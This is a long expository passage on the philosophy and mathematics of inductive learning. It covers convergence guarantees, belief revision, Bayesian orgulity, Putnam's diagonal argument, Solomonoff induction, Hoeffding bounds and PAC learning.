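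A stronger demand is that the method make only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that a method can meet this demand when deciding whether the mean of a random quantity is rational. His test uses a numbered list of all the rationals. From time to time it draws an interval around the sample mean, slightly wider than the expected error, and finds the first rational on the list that lies inside. If this rational comes early enough on the list, the test returns it as the mean. Otherwise it returns "irrational". The cut-off moves slowly down the list as data accumulate.

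If the mean is 1/3, the interval eventually excludes every rational listed before 1/3, and the test settles on 1/3. If the mean is irrational, the interval eventually excludes any given rational, and the first rational still inside it usually lies beyond the cut-off. The exceptions are irrational means that lie extraordinarily close to rationals early on the list. These exceptions have measure zero, so a number picked at random from an interval has probability 0 of being one. No test can eliminate every exception, because the set of irrational numbers, unlike the set of rationals, is not a countable union of closed sets.

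Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, shows that a computable test of this kind can recognise a set $A$ of rational numbers exactly when a trial-and-error machine of the kind Putnam and Gold studied can decide membership in $A$. If there is such a machine, the test uses Cover's procedure to find the mean and runs the machine on the result. Both settle, so the test does too. Conversely, suppose that a computable test works for every rational mean. It must then work when every observation is the same rational number $q$. Its answers on $q, q, q, \ldots$ therefore settle on whether $q$ belongs to $A$, so the test is itself a trial-and-error machine for $A$.

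So a computable test can settle in the limit whether the mean's number on the list belongs to a program that stops. It can't settle whether that program stops on every possible input, because trial and error can't decide this even when the mean is known.

### Which ways of revising beliefs can learn

The list in the characterization theorem resembles a ranking of possibilities by plausibility. Belief revision theory studies how such a ranking should change when someone learns something new. She believes whatever holds in the possibilities she ranks highest, and many philosophers have thought that she should change the ranking as little as she can. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, compare three policies:

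- **Conditioning** deletes every possibility that the new observation contradicts.
- **Lexicographic revision** deletes nothing, but moves all the possibilities that fit the observation above all those that don't.
- **Minimal revision** moves only the most plausible of the fitting possibilities to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showed earlier that conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn anything that is learnable, provided the initial ranking suits the problem. Minimal revision can't always do so, as Baccini and colleagues illustrate with three abstract possibilities. One can picture these as a lake that contains only perch, only trout, or both. An angler catches fish one at a time and eventually catches every species present.

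With conditioning, she first ranks "only perch" and "only trout" above "both". Catching a perch eliminates "only trout", and if she later catches a trout, she eliminates "only perch" and is left with "both". Lexicographic revision also ranks "both" first once she has caught the two species, and keeps it there.

With minimal revision and the same starting order, a perch puts "only perch" on top. A trout then puts "only trout" on top, because that is the most plausible possibility in which she could catch one. The next perch restores "only perch", and she switches between the two forever. Starting with "both" at the top doesn't help, since nothing would displace it in a lake with only perch. Starting with "both" level with "only perch" fails too, because every perch supports the two equally. No initial ranking works for all three lakes.

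Minimal revision succeeds in easier problems. Baccini and colleagues prove that an inquirer who revises minimally can learn the truth whenever some method could identify it with certainty, provided she begins by ranking all possibilities equally. These problems include all those with finitely many possibilities in which she can observe absences as well as presences. An angler who could also observe that there are no trout would have such a problem.

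The comparison changes when some observations are false. Suppose only finitely many reports are false and a true report later corrects each one. Conditioning then fails because the first false report permanently eliminates the actual world. Minimal revision loses its guarantee even for problems with finitely many possibilities and observable absences. Lexicographic revision still succeeds in problems where absences are observable, because it only lowers the actual world's rank after a false report and can raise it again.

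All three policies also assume that the inquirer can see at once what an observation rules out. Schulte reports that he and Kelly found a hypothesis whose correctness a step-by-step procedure can settle in the limit, but only by temporarily violating the seemingly banal principle that one should never accept a hypothesis that the data contradict. A reasoner of limited power may need more data before noticing that her data already contradict the hypothesis.

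### What the background assumptions contribute

The astronomer could not find out whether her radio source will keep bursting forever, because she considered every sequence possible. Suppose she learns enough about such sources to assume that an active one never stays quiet for more than 100 days. Then 101 quiet days in a row would refute the hypothesis that it will keep bursting forever, so she can settle the question in the limit.

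She doesn't need to know the number, only to assume that the quiet spells of an active source have some upper limit. Then "it will burst forever" is equivalent to "either no quiet spell ever exceeds 1 day, or none ever exceeds 2 days, or none ever exceeds 3 days, and so on". Each of these claims is refutable, so the theorem applies. But if quiet spells may grow longer without limit, the adversary's sequence is possible again. She can therefore use the theorem to check whether a proposed assumption is strong enough before she collects any data.

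The same thing has happened in neuropsychology. In 1994 Glymour asked whether researchers could discover how the mind's components connect by studying what brain-damaged patients can and cannot do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that some possible architectures produce exactly the same patterns of ability and disability, so no method is sure to find the right one from such evidence. Jeffrey Bub replied that a reliable method exists under certain restrictive assumptions about how the components connect. The dispute then depends on whether those assumptions are true of the brain, which is a question for neuroscientists.

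In particle physics, Schulte assumed that conservation laws can account for which particle reactions occur and which never do. His method selects laws that permit every reaction observed so far and forbid as many others as possible. If the laws forbid too much, some new reaction will reveal the error. On current data, the method's predictions agree exactly with those of the laws physicists had already adopted, such as the conservation of electric charge.

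The guarantee does not prove these assumptions. An observation can contradict some of them, as when a source bursts again after 101 quiet days. No method can settle others, such as whether a limiting frequency exists, without further assumptions. Someone who doubts induction altogether can therefore reject the assumptions along with the conclusion. An inquirer who accepts them gets a proof that her method will reach the truth, which Peirce could not offer for anything beyond ratios. She also knows which premises she would have to defend.

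## Bayesian learners and the impossibility of a universal method

Unlike the ornithologist who works down a list of hypotheses and gives one answer at a time, a Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a probability at once. She starts from a **prior**, her probabilities before she has any data. She then **conditionalizes** on new data by giving probability 0 to whatever the data rule out and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

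A Bayesian learner takes one of two coins from a drawer without knowing which. One is fair and the other lands heads with probability 0.75. Her prior gives each coin probability 1/2. A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.5. Each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. After two heads and a tail, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.53. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 480,000 to 1.

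A Bayesian learner can never learn something to which her prior gave probability 0. If she considers only two hypotheses about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the hypothesis that it is fair is closer to the truth than the other, she will become more and more certain that the coin is fair. Her prior therefore plays much of the role that background assumptions play for other inquirers.

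### What the convergence theorems promise

The best-known theorem about such learners goes back to the American mathematician Joseph Doob, who published it in 1949. Take any hypothesis $H$ whose truth depends only on the data sequence (leaving aside some sets of sequences too irregular to have a probability). Write $P_n(H)$ for the learner's probability for $H$ after $n$ observations, and $\mathbf{1}_H$ for the truth value of $H$, which is 1 if $H$ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem, which Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, state in much this form, is

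$$P\left(\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(H) = \mathbf{1}_H\right) = 1.$$

So the learner is certain that her probability for $H$ will approach the truth, even if no finite data could verify or refute $H$. For any positive margin, however small, there is another hypothesis that finitely many observations would settle, and she assigns a probability below that margin to the two hypotheses differing in truth value.

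David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result about two learners in 1962. Suppose that Bob gives a positive probability to every event to which Ann does. Then Ann is certain that, as they both see more of the same data, Bob's probabilities for all future events will converge to hers. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved convergence for hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough to contain arithmetic, provided that the observations taken together would distinguish any two possible worlds. This condition fails, for example, when someone hears only the results of a coin's tosses. She may learn the coin's bias, but she will not learn whether it is a nickel or a dime.

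Doob's theorem guarantees that a Bayesian learner's opinion will converge to the truth with probability 1, but that probability is calculated from the learner's own prior. A person who begins certain that a coin is fair is also certain that her opinion will converge to the truth, since she thinks it is already true. If the coin is biased, she will be wrong forever, which is consistent with the theorem because her prior gave a biased coin probability 0.

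### Why a mixture finds the true hypothesis

A stronger guarantee applies if the true hypothesis is on a numbered list and the learner gives it a positive weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives it from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but there is also a direct proof. Let hypothesis $i$ give probability $\mu_i(x)$ to a finite series of observations $x$, and let $w_i$ be its weight. The learner's own probability for $x$ is the weighted average, or **mixture**,

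$$\xi(x) = w_1\mu_1(x) + w_2\mu_2(x) + w_3\mu_3(x) + \cdots$$

Since no term is negative, $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\mu_i(x)$ for every $i$. The whole proof rests on this inequality.

Suppose first that the true hypothesis predicts every observation exactly, so that $\mu_i(x) = 1$ however much data arrives. Then $\xi(x)$ never falls below $w_i$. But $\xi(x)$ is also the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to each observation just before she made it. If infinitely many of these were below 0.99, the product would converge to 0. The same holds for any other bound below 1, so the probabilities she gives to the observations she goes on to make must converge to 1. If $w_i = 1/1{,}024$, at most ten of these probabilities can be 1/2 or less, because an eleventh would push the product below 1/1,024.

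If the true hypothesis involves chance, let $d_t$ be the difference between the learner's probability for the next outcome and the true one at step $t$. The inequality above implies that the logarithm of $\mu_i(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. Its expected value is a sum with one term for each step, and a standard result of information theory says that each term is at least twice the expected value of $d_t^2$. Therefore

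$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[d_t^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so $d_t$ must approach 0. With a weight of 1/1,024, the bound is about 3.5, so the learner can expect to be off by more than 0.1 at most 347 times. Here "with probability 1" is according to the true chances, not her prior, but the proof requires the truth to be on her list.

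### Belot's charge of arrogance

Some sets of hypotheses, such as all the possible biases of a coin, can't be put on a numbered list. Many philosophers have assumed that a learner would still converge to the truth if her prior spread its probability over the whole space of hypotheses. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) calls this assumption folklore and argues that there is fairly little truth in it. For a repeated process with finitely many outcomes, such as rolling a die, the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that a learner converges if her prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis about the chances. If the process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can meet this condition and still lead the learner to concentrate her probability on the wrong chances.

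Belot's main example is a class of questions that includes the astronomer's question of whether her radio source will burst infinitely often. Suppose she is a Bayesian with the following prior. With probability 1/2, every day is a fair coin toss between a burst and no burst. Otherwise, the source eventually stops bursting for good. The last burst then comes on day $k$ with probability $1/2^{k+1}$ (where $k = 0$ means no bursts), and the days before it are fair coin tosses.

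If the latest burst was on day $k$ and $m$ quiet days have followed, the odds that the source has only finitely many bursts are about $2^{m-k}$ to 1. So the astronomer starts to favour "it has stopped" once the silence has lasted as long as the whole record before it. If the source bursts on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, her odds on day 99 that it has stopped are about $6 \times 10^{23}$ to 1. After the burst on day 100, she gives odds of more than $10^{29}$ to 1 that it has not. She will keep switching between near-certainty that it has stopped and near-certainty that it has not, forever.

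Her prior gives the set of all such sequences probability 0. A fair coin has only a $1/2^k$ chance of landing tails $k$ times in a row right after toss $k$, and these chances shrink so fast that, with probability 1, this happens for only finitely many $k$. In effect, she has assumed through her prior that the silences of an active source don't keep growing in this way. The theorem in the limit would have required her to state such an assumption explicitly.

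Belot uses a topological notion of how common such failures are, which can be defined through a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of 0s and 1s to a sequence. A set of sequences is **meagre** if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of the set. A property is **typical** if the sequences without it form a meagre set. In the astronomer's case, the second player can add 0s on every turn until the astronomer thinks the source has stopped, then add a 1. Whatever the first player does, the astronomer never settles on an answer, so failure is typical for her.

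Belot proves this for every **open-minded** prior, meaning that no finite record would permanently settle which answer the learner thinks more likely. Other priors fail too, though sometimes on fewer sequences. For example, a learner who is sure from the start that every day is a fair coin toss will be wrong on every sequence where the bursts stop.

Belot objects that a Bayesian must assign probability 0 to her own failure, however hard the question, and so cannot have what he calls "a reasonable epistemological modesty". He doesn't blame her for failing, since every other method also fails on the question considered here. She also can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies like the hidden white raven, because the data would eventually rule out every false sequence.

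His companion paper, *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), extends the criticism to weather forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the days when she thought snow more likely than not, her average forecast approaches the proportion of those days on which it snowed, and likewise for the other days. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that she is calibrated but fails to be for typical sequences, whether or not her prior is open-minded.

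### Replies to Belot

Belot's argument matters only if typicality in this sense should affect what people believe. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue that typicality is self-defeating as a standard for priors, because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. It is typical for the share of heads to have no limit, since the second player can push it above 0.9 and below 0.1 on every turn. But anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share will approach 1/2, which is atypical, so a rule against being certain of atypical things would forbid that belief.

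Nielsen and Stewart agree that such a rule is implausible but think that Belot doesn't need it. On their reading, he claims only that a rational person *may* sometimes doubt that she will reach the truth when failure is typical, and the theorem rules out even this doubt. The fair coin example doesn't refute this weaker charge.

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger argues that the worry largely disappears if one thinks of learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations, rather than infinitely many. The astronomer illustrates how this could work. Her prior implies that after 20 days she has a chance of less than one in 1,000 of leaning towards the wrong answer. The chance is smaller after 40 days but never 0, so she isn't certain that she will be leaning towards the right answer on any particular date. However,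 she is still certain that she will eventually settle on the right answer, and Belot objected to that certainty.

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) drops the theorem's assumption of **countable additivity**, the requirement that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of Bayesian theory, rejected this requirement because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need probability 0, so the probabilities would sum to 0 even though some ticket must win. Elga points out that Bayesians who reject the requirement may doubt that they will converge.

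Nielsen and Stewart extend this reply. They prove that a learner can keep any probabilities she likes for finite records and still give probability 1 to every typical property. The results are strange if she uses the probabilities for a fair coin. She would be nearly certain that the share of heads will be close to 1/2 after a million tosses, and even closer to certain for a billion, but also certain that the share has no limit.

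According to Nielsen and Stewart, Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni object that some learners without countable additivity are also certain they will solve a particular hard inference problem. Nielsen and Stewart correctly answer that the reply to Belot requires only that some modest priors be allowed, not that all priors be modest.

*Deceptive Credences* (2020) makes a more serious objection, arguing that the modest priors of Elga and of Nielsen and Stewart support deception, in which a learner's probabilities converge to certainty about something false. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then draws a whole number. On heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. On tails, it comes from de Finetti's lottery, which gives each number probability zero. Every number is therefore possible evidence for heads with positive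 probability, but has probability zero on tails, so a learner who sees the number and conditionalizes becomes certain of heads, even though she knew beforehand that she would be wrong half the time.

Without countable additivity, a learner's guarantees are also less clear. With it, she is certain of nearly uniform convergence. For any small probability she chooses, she can exclude a set of worlds with a lower probability than that, and for each margin of error one sample size will be enough in all the remaining worlds. Nielsen published a theorem in 2021 that was intended to give the exact conditions under which this still holds without countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe 2026) shows that the theorem is false by constructing a learner who meets both of Nielsen's conditions and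 is certain to converge, but not nearly uniformly. The correct conditions are still unknown.

*Pride and Probability* identifies several natural classes of questions on which success is typical for Bayesian learners, so Belot's examples don't show that these learners usually fail. For instance, success is typical if the astronomer asks only whether the source will *ever* burst, because once a single 1 appears, the second player can't stop her from learning the answer. But every sufficiently complex class also contains questions on which success is not typical.

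Nobody disputes the mathematics of Belot's charge, but whether topological typicality should affect a person's confidence remains an open question. Nielsen and Stewart themselves are sympathetic to the view that it shouldn't. Whatever the answer, a learner cannot both rely on Doob's theorem and doubt its conclusion. She can allow for doubt by dropping countable additivity, but she then loses the general proof that she will converge. If she keeps countable additivity, her certainty of success follows from what she assumed in her prior, so it is not independent evidence that the prior is a good one.

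### Putnam's diagonal argument

A learner could try to avoid bad assumptions by putting every hypothesis on her list. The possible sequences are too many to number, but one can number the computer programs because each is a finite text. So some mixture gives positive weight to every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can calculate. By the proof for mixtures, it converges whenever one of these hypotheses is true. It doesn't cover worlds that no program can describe, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

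Sterkenburg considers a defence of this mixture that resembles Reichenbach's. People can only use computable methods, so a method that does about as well as every computable one would succeed whenever any method we could use would. The mixture has this property, because one can bound how far it falls behind any method on the list.

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an argument that answers the question of whether anyone can use the mixture. He meant it as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam thought that an adequate inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern and must itself be computable to count as a method, but he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

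In Sterkenburg's simplified version, the proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be any computable method that gives probabilities for the next symbol, 0 or 1. Build a sequence as follows:

1. Calculate the probabilities that $p$ gives to 0 and to 1 after the symbols so far.
2. Write down a symbol to which $p$ gives at most 1/2. There must be one, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

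Since $p$ is computable, so is the sequence. Yet $p$ never gives more than 1/2 to the symbol that comes next, while convergence would require these probabilities to approach 1. So $p$ fails on a computable pattern. (If a program can calculate the probabilities only to within a small error, it may be unable to tell whether one is exactly 1/2. It can then choose a symbol whose probability is at most 0.6, which serves just as well.)

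Carnap studied the family of rules that made trouble for Reichenbach. One of them gives a 1 the probability $(s + 1)/(n + 2)$ after $s$ ones in $n$ symbols. If we write 1 whenever the two probabilities are equal, the construction begins like this:

| Step | Ones so far | Probability of 1 | Symbol written | Probability it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
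| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has an obvious pattern, but Carnap's rule uses only the total numbers of 0s and 1s seen so far, so its probabilities settle near 1/2.

One could try to repair the rule by mixing it half and half with the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 1. The new method gives the first 1 a probability of 3/4, so the construction now begins with 0. This refutes the added hypothesis and leaves only Carnap's rule, so the sequence continues 1, 1 and then alternates 0, 1 forever. Adding that sequence to the mixture produces another computable method, which fails on another sequence.

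The mixture of all computable hypotheses is not itself computable, because a program that calculated it would have to sort the programs that always return a probability from those that sometimes run forever, and no program can do this. The Reichenbach-style defence therefore fails, since it requires the mixture to be the best method people can use, and people cannot use a method that is not computable.

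### Solomonoff's attempted escape

Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this problem in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. They allowed programs that may run forever, which makes it possible to list all programs by listing texts. A diagonal argument against such a list fails because it requires changing each program's answer, and a program that runs forever has no answer to change.

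We can get probabilities from programs by feeding a machine random bits, one coin toss at a time, and letting it print symbols as it reads. The probability of a series $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$. On some inputs the machine prints a few symbols and then runs forever without printing another. For example, the output might begin with 11 with probability 0.10, with 110 with probability 0.03 and with 111 with probability 0.05. The missing 0.02 is the chance that the machine prints 11 and nothing more. An assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall is called a **semi-measure**.

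We can approximate these numbers from below by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that have produced $x$ so far. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, but we never know how far below it we still are. Numbers that can be approximated in this way are called **semi-computable**.

Levin's framework contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every semi-computable semi-measure. The mixture also belongs to this class, as a universal method should.

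A learner predicts with a ratio rather than with the probability of a whole series. The ratio is the probability of $x$ followed by 1, divided by the probability of $x$. Although the approximations of both probabilities rise as the calculation continues, their ratio can rise or fall. If the approximations are 0.04 for the numerator and 0.10 for the denominator, her prediction is 0.40. It drops to 0.25 if the denominator then rises to 0.16, and rises to 0.67 if the two later reach 0.12 and 0.18.

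Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved in 2015 that the method's predictions are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If the predictions were semi-computable, we could build a sequence by writing 1s while searching for a point at which the prediction for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search must succeed, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the method converges on it. At that point we write a 0 instead, then return to writing 1s until the search finds another such point, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method gives less than 1/2 to every 0 in it and so does not converge on it. This contradicts the fact that the method converges on every computable sequence.

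The predictions are computable only in the limit, like the answers of the trial-and-error machines that Putnam and Gold studied. Putnam's original argument applies again at this higher level even if we count all predictors of that kind as usable, though it now uses a hypothetical device that determines which programs halt. Sterkenburg explains that the same happens at every further level.

Anyone who uses Solomonoff's method must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make the decision, it is hard to see in what sense anyone could use the method. A learner willing to accept an uncomputable method could instead use the plain mixture of computable hypotheses, whose probabilities, unlike those in Solomonoff's method, add up to 1.

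### Simplicity and the choice of machine

Solomonoff's supporters value his method partly because it seems to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. A given input of 10 random bits has a probability of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about one in a million, so sequences that a machine can produce from short inputs are more probable. The length of the shortest input that produces a sequence is, with some technical variations, the sequence's **Kolmogorov complexity**.

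This length depends on the machine. A universal machine can imitate all others, so the complexities that any two universal machines assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant, the length of the instructions one machine needs to imitate the other. The constant doesn't depend on the sequence, but it can be arbitrarily large.

Adding a shortcut to an ordinary universal machine can change its predictions. If the first input bit is 0, the new machine prints twenty 1s followed by 0s forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the old machine on the remaining bits. The new machine is also universal, but it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the sequence that changes after twenty 1s. After seeing twenty 1s, someone who uses it will therefore expect a 0 more strongly than a 1. This is a computational version of Goodman's "grue". If a 1 comes next, the shortcut is ruled out and the two machines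 give the same predictions from then on, so the guarantee of convergence gives no reason to prefer either.

Sterkenburg adds that the preference for short inputs contributes nothing to the guarantee. He shows that one can define the same class of methods without it, as mixtures with any computable positive weights. These methods converge because every hypothesis on the list has some weight. The weights must eventually shrink, since their sum is finite, but a billion complicated hypotheses could each have more weight than the simplest one. Simplicity may still be a good guide, but it needs a separate argument.

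Some researchers treat Solomonoff's method as an ideal that real learning systems should approximate. The advice to approximate it rules out no computable method, because any computable method counts as an approximation given a suitable machine and suitable limits on its running time. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Supporters answer the complaint that different machines give different predictions by saying that the predictions agree in the long run, and they answer the complaint that the method is not computable by recommending computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run, so the second answer undermines the first.

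### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning support a similar conclusion. In a simple version, a method sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol binary sequence and guesses the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so whatever the method guesses, it is right in four of the eight possible sequences. The same holds for longer sequences, so every method is right half the time when averaged over all of them.

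This average treats all sequences as equally probable, which is the prior that kept the probability at 1/2 for Peirce's tide-watcher no matter how many tides she saw. A learner who thinks some sequences more likely than others can reasonably expect to do better than chance. Putnam's argument shows, without averaging, that every computable method fails on some computable sequence on which another computable method would have succeeded. Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald have pointed out that the lesson also depends on what counts as success, since a weak enough standard allows a universal method.

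Sterkenburg concludes that every usable method has a restrictive **inductive bias**, a set of assumptions that help in some worlds and mislead in others. He applies this to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly. Sterkenburg finds this interesting because it identifies a particular bias, which can be compared with the data a network will be used on. He doesn't think the bias's resemblance to Solomonoff's prior explains why networks succeed.

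Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, draw the harsher conclusion that a proof that a machine learns a probability is circular if it assumes the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because this assumption already contains the structure the machine is supposed to learn. That seems too strong. Someone can assume that the tosses of a coin are independent and have a constant chance of heads without knowing what the chance is, and then learn something new from the data. But no finite record proves the assumption, so she has to defend it in some other way.

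### When consistency costs reliability

Limits on computation also explain Kelly and Schulte's finding that the norm of never accepting a hypothesis that the data contradict can prevent an inquirer from finding the truth.

Suppose a log begins with the text of a computer program. Each later entry is 0 if the program is still running at that step and 1 if it has stopped. An inquirer who knows the log is accurate wants to find out whether the program will run forever. She can succeed in the limit, as Putnam and Gold's machines do, by answering "forever" until a 1 appears.

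In doing so, she sometimes violates the norm. If the program will stop at step 1,000, that fact follows from its text by logic and arithmetic, so the first entry already contradicts "forever". To obey the norm, she must never say "forever" about a program that will stop, but to settle on the right answer for every program that won't, she must eventually say it.

No computable method can eventually answer "forever" for every program that never stops and also never give that answer for a program that does stop. If one could, anyone could run any program and feed its log to the method as it runs. Eventually, either the program would stop or the method would correctly answer "forever". This would decide for every program whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

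When a Bayesian learner reads the text of a program that will stop, the probability axioms require it to immediately give probability 0 to the claim that the program runs forever. A computable learner can't always do this and still become confident that a program runs forever whenever that is true. Logical induction, a more recent approach, relaxes the requirement by letting a reasoner keep intermediate probabilities for such claims until it has worked out whether they are true.

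## What a long-run guarantee says about finite time

Replacing the first billion answers of a method with nonsense does not change the worlds in which it converges to the truth, because convergence depends only on what a method does from some point on. An ornithologist who examined one raven per second without a break would need almost 32 years to reach the billionth, so she could follow the altered method for her whole career without getting a sensible answer.

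The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Salmon's 1991 essay on Reichenbach, describes a longstanding criticism that convergence as an aim allows "any crazy behaviour in the short run". The rival rules that pose a problem for Reichenbach's vindication are one example, and Laudan makes a similar complaint that nobody can tell when they have come closer to the truth. Every actual inquiry stops after finitely many observations, so someone who knows only that her method converges has no reason to prefer its current answer to the opposite one, and she can't say when the right answer will come.

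An inquirer can't get a guarantee about finite time just by choosing a fast method. Van Fraassen (2000) points out in *The False Hopes of Traditional Epistemology* that some rules pick up the actual regularities sooner than others, but which ones do depends on the conditions in which people use them. To get such a guarantee, she has to assume more about those conditions or ask for something other than speed.

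### Error bounds and what they assume

Peirce's wheat inspector already had a promise about finite samples, though it rested on an approximation. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an exact version. Let $\bar{X}$ be the share of better grain in $n$ independent draws and $p$ the true share. Then for every margin $t > 0$,

$$P\left(|\bar{X} - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Suppose the inspector wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. He needs $2e^{-0.005n} \le 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 40 / 0.005 \approx 737.8$, and 738 draws are enough whatever the true share is. The two-standard-error rule gives only 400, but it relies on a normal approximation, which Hoeffding's bound doesn't need.

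The proof shows where the assumptions are needed. For any $\lambda > 0$, the quantity $e^{\lambda n(\bar{X} - p - t)}$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the estimate is too high by $t$ or more, so the chance of such an overestimate is at most the quantity's expected value. Because the draws are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor for each draw. Each draw has a value between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8 - \lambda t}$. Setting $\lambda = 4t$ makes the whole product at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two bounds gives the 2 in front.

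Without independence, the product step fails. If the grain sticks together in clumps of ten identical grains and the inspector always draws a whole clump, he needs 738 clumps, or 7,380 grains. If all his grains come from one sack that holds a single grade, his estimate will be 0 or 1 however many he takes. Two years of daily weather records also contain about 730 observations, but wet days tend to follow wet days, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly. Van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who always announces the share of rainy days so far. His forecasts would soon be almost the same in summer and winter, and people would laugh at him even if the share was converging.

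If the draws are independent, the bound answers most of the objection for ratios. It gives the inspector a sample size in advance and excludes some rules that convergence allows. After 738 draws, the rival rule that adds a million imaginary earlier observations gives an estimate between 0.4996 and 0.5004, whatever the draws are. For a cargo with 80% better grain, it will certainly be off by about 0.3. A rule that adds only two imaginary observations differs from the sample share by at most 0.0014 after the same number of draws. The bound therefore doesn't single out the straight rule, but the remaining disagreement hardly matters.

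The 95% applies to the procedure, not the particular sample, as in Mayo's reading of "the long run". About one sample in twenty may mislead the inspector, and he won't know whether his is one of them. Reichenbach's gardener can't use Hoeffding's inequality, because he assumes nothing about independence.

### Probably approximately correct learning

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a similar standard for learning a rule instead of a ratio. Suppose a grower wants to predict which seedlings will survive a frosty night. She has a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules and assumes that one of them is right. She also assumes that her examples are drawn independently from the same source as future seedlings. A rule's error is the probability that it misclassifies the next example.

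The class allows **probably approximately correct (PAC) learning** if there is a learner such that, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and $\eta > 0$, a single sample size makes its error at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ for every source that fits a rule in $\mathcal{H}$. Since the same sample size has to work for every source, this is uniform convergence with a small probability of failure. Valiant also required the learner to find the rule in a reasonable amount of computing time.

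Suppose the grower has 1,000 candidate rules and picks any that fits all her examples. A rule with an error above 5% fits $n$ examples with probability below $0.95^n$, so the chance that at least one such rule fits them all is below $1{,}000 \times 0.95^n$. This bound falls below 5% at 194 examples. With a million candidate rules, she needs 328.

Infinite classes can also allow PAC learning, depending on their **VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension**, the largest number of inputs that a class's rules can label in every possible way. If the grower assumes that seedlings survive at or above some threshold temperature, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold lets a seedling survive at −4°C and kills it at −2°C. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) summarise the central result in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. The best worst-case error is roughly the VC dimension divided by $n$, and if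 the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every source.

Suppose the dimension is infinite and the grower will get $n$ examples. Some set of $2n$ inputs can then have any combination of labels. Suppose the source draws from these inputs with equal probability, and someone fixed each input's label beforehand by tossing a fair coin. Her sample will miss at least half of these inputs, and she will be wrong about half of those on average. Her expected error is therefore at least 1/4, however large $n$ is.

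### How fast the error shrinks

This argument uses a new source for each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues object that in practice the source usually stays the same while the learner collects more data. They therefore ask how fast the error shrinks on each fixed source. A class is learnable at rate $R$ if there is a learner such that, for every source that fits the class, there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ with

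$$\text{expected error after } n \text{ examples} \;\le\; C \cdot R(cn) \quad \text{for all } n.$$

The constants may be different for each source, so this is a weaker promise than PAC learning.

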